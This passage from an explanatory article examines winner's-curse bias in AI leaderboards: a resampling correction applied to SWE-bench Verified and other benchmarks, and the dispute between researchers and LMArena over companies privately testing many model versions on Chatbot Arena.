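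4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N).

The winner of a draw usually scored higher on that draw than on the full benchmark, for the same reason that the winner on the full benchmark probably scored higher there than it would on other tasks. The last step adjusts for scores being noisier on fewer tasks. Here √(268/500) is 0.73, so a correction of 0.90 points means winners scored about 1.2 points higher on the draws than on the full benchmark.

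Drawing all 500 tasks each time would handle near-ties badly. If two systems are equally good and one leads by two tasks through luck, the lead would count as a real advantage in full-size draws, which would tend to underestimate the bias. In smaller draws, the noise is larger compared with the lead, so the two systems swap places more often.

The method assumes that the set of systems is fixed and that the tasks are independent draws from one population. It allows systems to succeed and fail on the same tasks, as they often do. The proof that it removes most of the bias also assumes that systems fall into groups, with exactly equal ability within each group and clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealisation and warn that the correction can be too small or too large when real differences between systems are about the same size as the noise.

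SWE-bench Verified does not fully meet the independence assumption because its 500 tasks come from only 12 code repositories. When the team allowed for this in two ways, the correction for the leaders was 1.16 and 1.20 points. Ordinary resampling gave 1.12 points in the same check but 0.90 in the main results, so it is safer to read the correction as about one point.

Two tests suggest that the method works reasonably well. For each of 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half the tasks and scored them on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each system's true score, it reduced the winner's bias from 1.41 points to 0.21.

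A correction of 0.90 points matters because new records often raise the top score by less. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the correction. Those seven systems may still have been better than their predecessors. Xu and colleagues calculated the correction from a February 2026 snapshot, and the bias may have been different when the leaderboard had fewer entries.

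The order at the top is also uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled leaderboards, and the third-placed system in 26.4%. RULER puts 13 of the 173 entries in a leading group that the tasks can't reliably separate. Both leaders run Claude 4.5 Opus in elaborate agent software. The same model in the minimal mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8%, 2.4 points lower, and is also in the leading group. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the elaborate software is better, and the entries may also differ in reasoning effort.

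Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. These six show the main pattern:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% |
| Tau2-Bench, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.21% | 82.01% |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% |
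| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% |
| WildBench v2, general requests | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% |

The smallest benchmarks have the largest corrections, but the number of tasks is not the only influence. The retail and telecom tests have the same number of tasks and the same number of systems, yet their corrections are very different. On the telecom test, one system was clearly ahead, so luck had little effect on which one came first.

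Most of these corrections are small compared with how much luck can raise a score when settings are chosen separately for each problem. They also miss other sources of error. RULER treats each system's answers as fixed, so it leaves out random variation between runs. It also can't correct for flawed tests or for results that a developer saw but did not submit.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

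A dispute about Chatbot Arena concerns unsubmitted results. On this general leaderboard, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before publishing one. They counted 27 versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. When a company tests many versions and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating tends to be inflated (the winner's curse), even though each rating comes from honest votes. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

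The team estimated the benefit with a simulation, but one passage of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. The leaderboard's operator replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This objection is sound, because for normally distributed ratings the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27.

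The simulation also mixes luck with real improvement, because its versions differ in true ability. A company that picks the highest-rated version will usually release a better model. LMArena considers this a useful service, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly answered that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This does not answer the criticism, because the winner's curse results from ordinary noise. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The higher of two identical copies would then be rated about 6 points too high on average, and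 the highest of 27 about 22 points too high.

LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible if each version receives more votes than the two copies did. Luck therefore probably adds 10 or 20 points in realistic cases, which is much less than 100 but enough to change the order of close competitors.

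The two sides also disagree about who can test models privately. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer can test private versions if there is capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, it reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

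LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found this answer disappointing, because a company can still choose which model to release based on the scores. When only one score is published, readers can't see how many versions the company tested, which they need to know to judge how much of the score may be luck.

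New votes reduce the bias because they arrive after the company has chosen a version. But if the rating combines old and new votes, the bias shrinks only gradually. A model that was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 points too high after 3,000 more. If a company tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish the scores of all private versions and to limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three.
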